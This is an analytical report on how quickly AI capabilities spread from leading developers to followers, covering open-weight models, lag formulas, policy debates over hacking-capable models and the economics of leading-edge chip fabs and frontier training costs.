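Even a company that has the weights needs a lot of hardware to serve many customers. K3 barely fits on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for commercial use, according to Northflank (2026). Hyperstack's 32-chip system accepted at most 49 requests at once. Businesses also find open models harder to deploy. In Mozilla's survey, 51% of developers had deployed one in production, compared with 63% for closed models.

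Customers can get around much of this by buying access from a hosting company or choosing a smaller model. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on a single chip scored 23 points below the top of the index, and the best that runs on a single server scored 10 points below. A shortage of chips would limit how much anyone could use K3, but it would also limit closed developers, as Moonshot's own suspended subscriptions show. The shortage would give the original developer a monopoly only if that developer controlled the chips.

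The harder objection is that copying a model doesn't teach a developer to make its successor. Liang agreed in 2024 that the real gap between China and the United States was between originality and imitation, and he wanted DeepSeek to invent more. Lambert thinks Chinese developers have since gone beyond imitation. Moonshot says that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as its predecessor, K2, and Lambert believes copying from American models contributed little. The efficiency figure is Moonshot's own, but a company that had only downloaded someone else's weights could not have made those changes.

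In March Lambert thought the gap was more likely to grow than shrink, but in July he judged that K3 had cut it to perhaps three to five months. He still expects American closed developers to pull ahead in some areas, especially where they can learn from how customers use their products. SemiAnalysis also argues that fast catch-up hurts the leaders less than it first appears, because a leader that discovers a new kind of capability jumps ahead again. Lambert thinks this makes the leaders' position precarious, because cheaper models will soon do the old things and the leaders have to keep finding new ones that customers will pay for.

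## The case that capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Forecasters who expect AI capabilities to stay concentrated and those who expect them to spread rapidly may be describing parts of the same process. Pilz and colleagues expect each capability to spread, but only after the companies that had it first have moved on to more advanced ones. If they are right, a model like Kimi K3 can come within months of the frontier while the leaders stay ahead.

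### Cheaper for followers, better for leaders

Pilz and colleagues start from what a developer gets for its money. An investment of *i* dollars buys a number of operations that depends on the price of chips, and the developer's algorithms turn those operations into a model with a certain performance, *p*. If *f*ₕ stands for the first conversion and *f*ₐ for the second, then

$$p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)$$

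The combined function, *f*꜀, is compute efficiency. Cheaper chips improve the first conversion, from investment to compute, and better algorithms improve the second, from compute to performance, so the whole curve of performance against investment rises from year to year.

As training becomes more efficient, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance achievable on a given budget also rises, which they call the performance effect. As long as more money still buys better performance, any efficiency improvement that gives followers cheaper models also gives leaders better ones.

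A hypothetical example shows both effects. Suppose that compute efficiency rises sixfold a year and that a capability, X, would initially cost $3 billion. Two developers have fixed budgets for training compute, one of $1 billion and the other of $40 million.

| Year | Cost of capability X | What $1 billion buys, at year-0 efficiency | What $40 million buys, at year-0 efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
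| 0 | $3 billion | $1 billion | $40 million |
| 1 | $500 million | $6 billion | $240 million |
| 2 | $83 million | $36 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 3 | $14 million | $216 billion | $8.6 billion |

The large spender can train a model with capability X before the end of the first year, the small one during the third, and an individual with $1 million not until the fifth. By year 3, however, the large budget buys 72 times what X originally required. The large budget remains 25 times the small one, and that ratio grows only if the leader raises its spending faster than the follower. Leaders have done this before. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020 and cite a report of up to $100 million for GPT-4 three years later.

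Performance in this framework is a direct measurement, such as a language model's error in predicting text. A capability is something the model can do in the world, and it may appear fairly suddenly once performance passes a threshold. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest spenders to have each new capability almost to themselves, perhaps even as a monopoly, until efficiency gains let others develop it.

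### How long the follower takes

Pilz and colleagues do not calculate a lag, but one follows from their framework if budgets and efficiency grow at steady rates. Let the leader's budget today be *B* and the follower's be *B/k*. Both budgets grow by a factor *s* each year, and compute efficiency grows by a factor *e* (a growth factor here, not the mathematical constant). Multiplying a budget by compute efficiency gives effective compute. After *t* years, the follower's effective compute, measured at today's efficiency, is

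$$\frac{B}{k}\,(e\,s)^t$$

The follower reaches the leader's present level when this equals *B*, so

$$(e\,s)^t = k \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln e + \ln s}$$

With *k* = 25, *e* = 6 and *s* = 2.4, the lag is 3.22 / (1.79 + 0.88), or about 1.2 years. Effective compute grows 14.4-fold a year at these rates, so a follower that is 25-fold behind needs slightly more than a year. The value of *s* is the growth rate Cottier and colleagues found for the cost of final training runs. The sixfold efficiency gain is a round number, and estimates of the actual gain vary widely.

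| Budget ratio *k* | Efficiency growth *e* | Budget growth *s* | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 12 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 6 | 1 (no growth) | 1.8 |
| 25 | 6 | 4 | 1.0 |

A leader that quadruples its budget relative to the follower's, from 25 times to 100 times, extends its lead by only about six months. For a given budget ratio, the lag depends only on the product of *e* and *s*, so quite different assumptions about each can give the same lag. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that efficiency grows 3.9-fold a year and investment about 3.6-fold, which also gives a lag of 1.2 years for a follower with a twenty-fifth of the leader's budget.

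Faster growth in spending shortens the lag because the follower's budget is growing too. If only the leader's budget grows, the follower needs 1.8 years to reach today's frontier, and the lag then lengthens by about half a year every year. The formula therefore applies better to a follower that can keep raising money, such as a well-funded company, than to a university department.

### If efficiency gains are unequal

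The formula assumes that capability depends on effective compute alone. This is roughly true of the best models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and attributed 80% to 90% of frontier performance on a broad knowledge and reasoning test to training compute. But among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much from their compute as others. Efficiency could differ more than 40-fold even between models from the same company. The study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and relied on outside estimates of compute for many large closed models.

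A follower's skill changes the effective value of *k*. If it gets five times as much from each dollar as the leader does, its lag falls from 1.2 years to 0.6, the same as for a follower that has a fifth of the leader's budget and is as efficient as the leader. If it gets only a quarter as much, its lag rises to 1.7 years. The formula also assumes that developers must train a model to have its capabilities. If a leader publishes its weights or a thief steals them, the lag in access disappears whatever the budgets are.

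Leaders may also keep some improvements to themselves. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but published almost none of this information about GPT-4 in 2023. Companies such as Google can also use chips they design themselves for less than outsiders pay to rent them. If the leader's efficiency grows sixfold a year but the follower's only fourfold, the follower needs 1.4 years to reach today's frontier, and the lag then grows by roughly two months a year.

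Large developers might gain more even from published methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that trained small language models with older and newer designs and measured how much compute each needed for the same result. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over its predecessor grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range tested. The researchers estimated that all the advances they studied had raised efficiency about 3,360-fold at the amount of compute notable models typically used in 2023, compared with perhaps 20-fold for very small runs. That 2023 amount was far below what the largest runs used, but it was still a long extrapolation from the experiments, whose largest model had only 29 million parameters. The finding is bad news for hobbyists and academics who train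 at small scale. It matters less for a company with a twenty-fifth of a leader's budget, which trains at a scale where the newer methods already work well.

### If the leaders stop spending more

If the leader's budget stops growing while the follower's still rises 2.4-fold a year, the follower matches the leader's budget in under four years and the lag disappears. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that leaders can keep increasing their compute only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it. They write that revenue has grown fast enough so far, but they don't assume that this will continue.

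A leader might also pause for safety. Pilz and colleagues discuss proposals for frontier developers to pause together when a model proves too dangerous, and warn that during a long pause a growing number of other developers would reach the same point. If the leaders paused for six months and a follower with a 1.2-year lag kept going, the lead would shrink by about two-fifths.

### Ceilings and contests

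A constant lead in effective compute matters only if extra performance is useful. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better digit reader would hardly help anyone. Pilz and colleagues expect followers to catch up when the leaders reach such a ceiling, because the access effect continues after the performance effect stops mattering.

In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models in general. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 with one whose spending grows 3.6-fold a year. The gap in the two developers' models' ability to predict text widens for some years, then shrinks, because both models approach the same limit. Gundlach and colleagues are less sure that this holds when models learn from their own attempts at problems instead of from a fixed body of human text, and developers now rely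 heavily on such training.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which all three also helped write, shows that whether the gap closes depends on the measure. On any measure with an upper limit, it eventually closes, even if the leader's spending grows exponentially and the follower's stays flat. On measures without a limit, it usually doesn't. Suppose the leader's model gets 1% of the steps in a task wrong and the follower's gets 2% wrong. Their accuracy per step is 99% and 98%, and they have an even chance of completing 69 and 34 steps without a mistake. If both then cut their error rates tenfold, their accuracy rises to 99.9% and 99.8%, but the numbers of steps rise to 693 and 346, so the gap in steps widens.

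A customer who checks the work every few minutes will therefore see the models converge, while one who wants to leave a model working unattended for a week will see the leader's advantage grow. This distinction makes the disagreement about whether "good enough" models will satisfy the market more precise. It also affects whether leaders keep spending, since Fogelson and colleagues expect extra investment to bring only a temporary advantage wherever what customers pay for has an upper limit.

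A small lead is enough in some uses. A trading firm profits from being slightly faster than its rivals, and a lawyer needs a better argument than the other side's. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating such zero-sum contests even if their models are only marginally better. But chance weakens this effect. If a model's strength in a contest grew with the square root of its effective compute, a 25-fold advantage would make the leader five times as strong, and it would win about five contests in six no matter how good both sides became. With a twofold advantage, it would win only about 59%.

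A leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical lead. For example, Google has built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, and users may not bother to switch to an equally good rival. If progress hits a ceiling, other developers are therefore more likely to match the leader's capability than to take its revenue.

### A limited period to prepare

Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first at the largest spenders, but they note exceptions. AlphaFold, a specialized system that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon. For general-purpose models, they call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period". In that time, leading developers could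 warn governments and use their better models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Governments could restrict laboratory equipment and require companies that make DNA to screen orders.

The "adaptation buffer" that Toner described in 2025 is similar, but it can start as soon as people can clearly forecast a dangerous capability, before any model has it. Its length is therefore the warning time plus the lag. Better forecasting can make the buffer start earlier, and modest delays in releasing models can make it end later. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for the ability to help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to having it.

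She opposes indefinite efforts to stop such capabilities from spreading. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because a bomb needs a lot of enriched uranium. If that amount kept falling, governments would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. The Knight First Amendment Institute also describes uranium as a physical bottleneck that made nuclear controls enforceable, though at enormous cost.

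With the growth rates in the worked example, an attacker with a thousandth of the leader's budget would need about 2.6 years to train an equivalent model. But it can get one sooner by waiting for a richer developer to publish one. The buffer therefore depends mostly on how far the best open-weight developer is behind the leader, and on whether that developer keeps publishing its models.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organizations so they could secure their software, in a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic later reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, according to SC Media UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. Defenders had some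 time, but only months. By November, Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks for testing attacks.

### Objections to relying on the buffer

A buffer of months may be too short. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that many systems remain unpatched for months or years after a fix exists, so discovering more flaws can make things worse if nobody repairs them. Even a large increase in patches therefore solves only part of the problem. Governments may also spend part of the buffer deciding what to do. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration banned worldwide access to Mythos, then lifted its restrictions at the end of June. Lawfare urged the administration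 to hire technical staff and standardize its evaluations before the next such model.

Restricted access can also fail early. Just Security reported that at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. Breaches like this could give a few skilled attackers the model's capabilities long before anyone publishes an equivalent model, and defenders might not know.

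Other critics worry that restrictions delay defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) compares controlled access with broad release in a mathematical model where attackers and defenders both gain capabilities over time. In the model, the case for broad release is stronger the sooner attackers would get a capability anyway, because withholding it then mainly delays defenders. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that open models lower overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than the models improve and attackers obtain them. A limited program like Glasswing is meant to give defenders a head start, but it helps only those the company chooses.

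That choice is a form of power. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that export controls and restricted releases could concentrate control in a few companies and US agencies, and divert money and attention from repairing vulnerable systems. Toner's proposal partly addresses this concern, since most of the measures she suggests, such as better disease monitoring and plans for recovering from cyberattacks, do not require restricting access to a model.

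Defenders may be able to do little about some dangers, however much time they have. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a protein model that helps someone design a toxic agent for which even a much better model might not find a cure. They think governments may have to restrict such capabilities directly. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because public and private models would gain the capability at about the same time.

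## What a leading-edge chip fab costs and why few firms run one

Leading-edge chip fabs became so expensive that most firms stopped building them, and the argument that AI will concentrate as chipmaking did starts from this fact. A new fab costs around $20 billion, which few companies can spend on a single plant. But the ability to get enough working chips out of a fab has been at least as scarce as the money to build one. Intel, Samsung and several governments have had the money for years, and none has matched TSMC.

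### The price of one fab

Bown and Wang (2024) put the price of a new fab on the order of $20 billion, and TSMC's plans in Arizona suggest a similar figure. In July 2026 the company announced another $100 billion of investment there, bringing the total to $265 billion. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the new money would probably build four or more fabs, including plants that package finished chips. That averages $25 billion each for four or $20 billion each for five. The wafer fabs may cost more than the average, since packaging plants are usually cheaper.

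As a rule of thumb, equipment accounts for about three-quarters or a little more of the cost of a leading-edge fab, and the land, building and clean room account for the rest. A $20 billion fab would contain at least $15 billion of equipment.

The most expensive machines are for lithography, which uses light to print the circuit pattern on the wafer. Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, creating a plasma that emits light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. ASML is the only company that sells these machines. A standard one costs a little over $200 million, and the newer "high-NA" type, which has wider optics and prints finer lines, costs nearly twice as much. A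 fab with 20 standard machines would spend more than $4 billion on them, about a fifth of a $20 billion budget.

Owning the newest machine does not make a company the leader, however. Intel began installing a high-NA machine in 2024, but TSMC doesn't plan to use one until 2030, according to 张's account of its October 2026 earnings call in *台积电法说会*. When an analyst suggested that this put TSMC behind some rivals, Wei disagreed. He expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production by 2030.

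### What the three leaders spend each year

In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and in October *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reported that the company was keeping to the new range. TSMC has set aside 70% to 80% of the budget, or between $42 billion and $51 billion, for advanced processes. The rest pays for specialty chips, packaging, testing and the masks that carry circuit patterns. Over the previous three years combined, the company spent $101 billion (TSMC, 2026). For 2027, Goldman Sachs forecasts capital spending of $85 billion and UBS forecasts $90 billion.

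These are budgets, and actual spending varies from quarter to quarter. TSMC spent $11.1 billion in the first quarter, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third. *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (金融界, 2026) reports the third-quarter figure. TSMC would have to spend at least $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of its budgeted range.

TSMC can pay for this out of its own sales, whereas a newcomer with no chip revenue would have to raise the whole sum from outside. TSMC's revenue for 2026 should be about $176 billion if the fourth quarter matches its forecast, which would put capital spending at around 35% of revenue. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, doesn't expect that ratio to jump, because revenue has been growing faster than capital spending. Even so, TSMC (2026) told investors in January that it had questioned cloud companies about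 their demand for AI chips and checked their finances, and Wei admitted to being "very nervous" about the investment.

Intel has a much smaller budget and more trouble paying for it. In July it raised its planned 2026 capital spending to more than $20 billion, according to *Intel says supply, not demand, is its ceiling* (Hsiao, 2026). *英特尔盘后大跌23%，第四季度业绩指引低于预期* (李, 2026) reports that in October Intel put the figure at $20 billion and said spending would rise sharply in 2027, when it may generate no free cash flow. Intel sold $20 billion of new shares in August, and the US government had already invested $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company.

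Samsung's spending is harder to compare. *Samsung was the top investor among global chipmakers with nearly $60 billion* (Farooqui, 2026) gives that sum for "last year" in one sentence and for 2026 in the next. The figure also covers Samsung's whole semiconductor business, including memory chips, of which Samsung is one of the largest makers. Samsung probably spends far less than TSMC on leading-edge logic chips, which compute rather than store data. But memory gives Samsung a source of money that Intel lacks. *Samsung Electronics to break ground on 2nd fab in Taylor* (Nam, 2026) reported in July that chips had made Samsung the world's most profitable company.

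### Rock's law

A leading-edge fab cost about $1 billion in the mid-1990s and costs $20 billion to $25 billion thirty years later. The cost has doubled every six and a half to seven years, growing 10% to 11% a year. Under a rule named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, it would have doubled every four years, growing 19% a year, and would now be about $180 billion. General inflation accounts for about a quarter of the actual yearly growth, and today's fabs also tend to process more wafers.

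Fab costs have therefore risen, but much more slowly than Rock's law predicts. Even the law's rate is slow compared with the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Cottier and colleagues found in the cost of final training runs. But a chipmaker has to spend more than the price of one fab to compete with TSMC, which has nearly 25 construction projects under way. A company at the leading edge also has to develop each new manufacturing process.

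An established firm can reuse some of its equipment when it moves to a new node. TSMC is converting machines from its 5nm lines to make 3nm chips, and Huang said that gross margins on a node are generally very high once the company has fully written off the machines. TSMC can therefore sell chips from old, paid-for equipment while it spends on new fabs. A newcomer would start with only new machines. If its process failed, it could resell many of them but would lose its spending on development.

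### Why hundreds of steps are hard to get right

A leading-edge chip goes through hundreds of process steps, and a fault in one can ruin it. The share of chips on a wafer that work is called the yield. Suppose that a process has 500 steps, that each succeeds 99.9% of the time for a given chip, and that one failure at any step destroys the chip. If failures at different steps are independent, the yield is

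$$0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$$

or 61%. To reach 90%, the average step would have to succeed 99.979% of the time.

| Success rate per step | Yield after 500 steps | Yield after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 95% | 90% |

Processing a wafer costs nearly the same whether its chips work or not. If a wafer costs $20,000 to process and has room for 60 large chips, each working chip costs $370 at a yield of 90%, about $550 at 61% and more than $1,100 at 30%. A fab with a 30% yield has to charge three times as much per chip as a rival with a 90% yield to cover the same costs, even if their machines are identical.

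Large chips suffer most. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, with *D* defects per square centimetre, and a chip has an area of *A* square centimetres, then

$$\text{yield} = e^{-AD}$$

With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 90% for a 1 cm² phone chip and 45% for an 8 cm² AI processor. With 0.3 defects, the yield falls to 74% for the phone chip and 9% for the AI processor. A process can therefore be good enough for phones but useless for the largest AI chips. Designers reduce the problem by adding spare circuits and selling chips with faulty sections switched off, so real yields can be better than the formula predicts.

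Engineers raise the yield by finding and adjusting the steps that cause defects. This is slow, partly because a wafer may take about three months to go through the whole process. Wei said in April that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. Including process development, he put the total at five to seven years for A14, the node that TSMC plans to launch in 2028. By July 2026, TSMC already had a yield of nearly 90% on an A14 memory test circuit, two years before it expected to sell any A14 chips in volume.

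Even TSMC, the leader, moves to a new node gradually. It began volume production at 2nm in the fourth quarter of 2025 and described the yield as good. The node accounted for only 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third, and TSMC expected the fast expansion of 2nm production to lower its overall gross margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of the year.

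### Customers who have to commit early

A foundry also needs customers before it can prove that its process works. Each process has its own design rules, so a chip designed for TSMC cannot simply be made at Samsung. Wei said in January that a customer needs two to three years to make full use of an advanced technology in a design, and another one to two years to increase production.

Foundries help customers start early by giving them a process design kit, a set of rules and models for the planned process. Intel, for example, sent some customers version 0.9 of the kit for its 14A process in October 2026, although production won't start until 2028. A customer that signs up at that stage risks having a finished design and no working chips.

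A weak foundry needs large orders to improve its yield, but customers want to see a good yield before they place large orders. TSMC has less trouble because customers have seen it deliver on earlier nodes. Wei said government support and rich owners haven't worried him much because, in his view, the fundamentals are technology, manufacturing and customers' trust, and money helps with these only indirectly.

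A shortage of TSMC's chips may help its rivals escape this trap. Prices for leading-edge wafers have risen by about 30% in two years and customers have to wait longer for them, according to *삼성전자, 美 테일러로 파운드리 승부수…인텔과 맞불* (권, 2026). Amazon and Google were reportedly considering Samsung as a manufacturer in December 2026, but Lee thought Samsung's chances depended on yield (*TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*, 2026).

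### How much chipmakers learn from their rivals

If experience reduces costs, the company with the highest output keeps getting further ahead, unless rivals pick up much of what it learns and can follow it at low cost. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) measured how much firms learned from their own production and from each other's, using quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992. The data covered seven generations of DRAM, a standard memory chip. As much as 90% of output could be defective early in a generation, and the share could fall below 10% with experience.

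They described a firm's cost of making one more chip, *c*, as

$$c = v\,E^{-b}, \qquad E = Q_{\text{own}} + \alpha\,Q_{\text{home}} + \gamma\,Q_{\text{abroad}}$$

Here *v* stands for the firm's other advantages and disadvantages, and *E* is its effective experience. The three *Q*s are the numbers of chips of that generation made so far by the firm, by its rivals at home and by firms abroad. *α* and *γ* measure how much a firm learns from other firms' output, where zero means nothing and one means as much as from its own.

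Costs fell by about 20% each time experience doubled (*b* = 0.32). *α* averaged 0.28 and *γ* averaged 0.32, so a firm learned more than three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. Whether the rival was in the same country made no clear difference. But a typical firm's rivals together produced more than three times its own output, so it gained more experience from them than from its own factories.

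In a hypothetical market, a leader has made 80 million chips, a newcomer 10 million and all other firms 110 million. If both spillover rates are 0.3, the leader has experience equivalent to making 116 million chips, and the newcomer 67 million. The newcomer's costs are then about 19% higher than the leader's, but would be about 95% higher without spillovers.

Irwin and Klenow had no data on firms' actual costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares, assuming Cournot competition. Their first statistical method left the size of the spillovers very uncertain, and the precise estimates came from a second method with a stronger assumption about how costs fall. DRAM was also a standard product that many firms made, whereas a foundry makes hundreds of different designs for customers who expect secrecy.

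Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied more recent chipmaking using confidential industry data for 2004 to 2019. Like Irwin and Klenow, they used a model of the market to estimate costs that firms don't publish. Their February 2026 revision reports a learning rate of about 22% and substantial learning across borders. When they left out the cross-border learning, the estimated learning effects were much smaller.

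The two studies differ on whether experience with one generation helps with the next. Irwin and Klenow found a significant benefit in only two of seven generations, so leading at one node gave a firm little advantage at the next. Goldberg and colleagues found that experience with one technology did help foundries with others. Their study is the better guide to TSMC because it covers foundries and a later period, and it suggests that a long record at the leading edge has lasting value.

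Both studies suggest that chipmaking knowledge spreads more than the small number of leading firms would imply. Goldberg and colleagues think much of it passes between foundries through customers and equipment suppliers, as well as through licences, joint research and engineers who change jobs. Companies and governments can cut off most of these channels. The researchers found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.

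A company can also lose knowledge when it moves a process between its own sites. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yields improved because engineers deliberately worked to raise them, and that some of what the engineers learned was specific to the site where they developed the process. TSMC starts its newest nodes in Taiwan so that production can stay close to its researchers. The loss can be temporary, however. Wei said in January that the yield at TSMC's first Arizona fab was almost equal to that in Taiwan, about a year after the fab had reached high-volume production.

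### From about 25 firms to three

The number of leading-edge chipmakers has clearly fallen, though the exact count depends on the definition of "leading-edge". Node names are now marketing labels and no longer measure any part of the chip.

| Node | First volume production | Firms that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 130nm | About 2001 | About 25 |
| 65nm | About 2005 | About 15 |
| 28–32nm | About 2010 | About 10 |
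| 14–16nm | 2014–15 | Intel, Samsung, TSMC, GlobalFoundries, UMC and, later, SMIC |
| 7nm | 2018 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel and, later, SMIC |
| 3nm | 2022 | Samsung, TSMC, Intel |
| 2nm | 2025 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |

Some firms have left leading-edge chipmaking. In 2014 IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over IBM's chip plants. In 2018 GlobalFoundries gave up its 7nm process, although it had begun installing EUV machines, and Taiwan's UMC also stopped trying to reach new nodes. Both companies stayed in business by making older kinds of chips, which still have a large market.

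Sutton's formula gives a rough idea of how much of the decline rising costs can explain. The formula relates the number of firms to the square root of the ratio of market size to fixed cost. A leading-edge fab cost perhaps $2.5 billion in the early 2000s and costs eight to ten times as much now. World chip sales grew nearly sixfold, from about $140 billion in 2001 to about $800 billion in 2025. According to the formula, these changes would have reduced 25 firms to about 20, but only three remain.

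The calculation leaves out the cost of developing processes, which also rose steeply, and it uses sales of all chips when only some come from the leading edge. But its result is so far from the actual number that other causes must have mattered. The formula assumes every firm is equally efficient, but if one firm has a yield of 90% and another 30%, the weaker one may have to leave a market that could easily have supported both. Foundries also let a company give up its fabs and still sell advanced chips, as AMD did when it spun off the factories that became GlobalFoundries.

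Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel have remained at the leading edge since SMIC, under export controls, failed to move beyond 7nm on schedule. The market may not support three profitable firms. Intel's foundry business lost $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.85 billion in the third, and most of its second-quarter revenue came from Intel itself. In the first quarter, TSMC had 38% of a broadly defined market for chip manufacturing and packaging, compared with 6% for Intel and 4% for Samsung. Intel and Samsung continue partly because other businesses, shareholders and governments fund them.

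### The pursuers in late 2026

How far a chipmaker lags behind TSMC depends on which milestone is compared. A company can make its first 2nm chips soon after TSMC but still need years before it can make them cheaply for outside customers.

| Chipmaker | Milestone | TSMC reached it | The follower reaches it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 2nm-class chips for its own products | Late 2025 | Late 2025 | About zero |
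| Samsung | 2nm volume production for a large customer | Late 2025 | Second half of 2027 (plan) | About 2 years |
| Rapidus | First 2nm volume production | Late 2025 | Fiscal year 2027 (plan) | About 2 years |
| SMIC | 7nm-class chips | 2018 | 2022–23 | 4 to 5 years |
| SMIC | Chips approaching 5nm class | 2020 | Late 2025 | About 5 years |
| China's toolmakers | Commercial chips made with their own EUV machines | 2019, with ASML's | 2028–30 (target) | 9 to 11 years |

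**Intel** led the industry until the mid-2010s. Despite having plenty of money, it lost the lead when it could not get an adequate yield from its 10nm process, which it had planned for about 2016 and did not ship in volume until 2019. It has nearly caught up in launch dates, having introduced its 18A process at about the same time as TSMC's 2nm. Intel has since cut the cost of 18A by 40%, according to *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026), and the yield was still improving by a double-digit percentage in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC had called its 2nm yield good about a year earlier, so Intel is probably at least a year behind in manufacturing. Its next process, 14A, is due in 2028, the same year as TSMC's A14.

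Samsung started 3nm production a few months before TSMC in 2022 but struggled with yield, which shows that an early launch can mean little. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* that Samsung's foundry business was approaching full use in August 2026 after a long period with idle machines. By October Samsung expected its 2nm orders for the year to be more than double those of 2025, and it planned to start making a large customer's new 2nm product in the second half of 2027. It was still working to stabilize the yield, 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*.

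Samsung's fabs in Taylor, Texas, have suffered from the shortage of customers. Samsung announced the first fab in 2021 and planned to open it in 2024. In August 2026 the Korean press expected it to start up by the end of the year, but in October Samsung listed the start-up in its plans for 2027. The company plans to start building a second fab there at the end of 2026 and reach mass production in 2030, which fits Wei's estimate that construction and ramp-up take three to five years.

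Rapidus, which Japanese companies founded in 2022 with government backing, is trying to enter at 2nm without having made any earlier node. It licenses the technology from IBM and started a pilot line in Hokkaido in 2025. Early estimates put the cost of reaching mass production at about ¥5 trillion, or more than $30 billion. A two-year lag, as planned, would be remarkable for a new company, but Rapidus still has to show that it can get a good yield and attract customers who could go to TSMC.

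Elon Musk's planned Terafab would be another newcomer. When asked about it in April, Wei repeated that there are "no shortcuts" to building a fab. By October the two sides were discussing whether TSMC could use some of Terafab's capacity, and Wei insisted that TSMC must run any plant it used. If they agree on those terms, Musk's money will add to the world's supply of chips without creating a fourth leading-edge manufacturer.

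SMIC has the money and a large home market, but export controls prevent it from buying EUV machines. Its older lithography machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC splits them into several exposures, each with its own alignment and etching steps. If this added 100 steps to the 500 in the earlier example, the yield would fall from 61% to 55% and every wafer would cost more. SMIC reached 7nm this way, with a lag of four to five years. The method becomes less practical at each new node, so the lag may grow. The head of ASML's estimate of 10 to 15 years for China's chipmakers is partly a judgement about how long they will lack EUV.

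China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had completed a prototype, which could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to machines that made commercial chips in volume. The Chinese team already knows that the method works, but it has to replace the specialist suppliers of mirrors and lasers that ASML spent those years developing.

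## What it costs to develop a frontier model

A leading-edge fab costs around $20 billion, but the cost of a frontier model depends on what is counted. For most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, the final training run would cost less than about $160 million at ordinary rental prices. The company spent roughly $4 billion on R&D compute in 2025, and by November 2026 it had committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on computing. Confusing these sums can lead to errors of a factor of thousands.

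### The final training run

Denain and Wu calculate the cost of a run from the number of operations it takes:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{R \times u \times 3600} \times p$$

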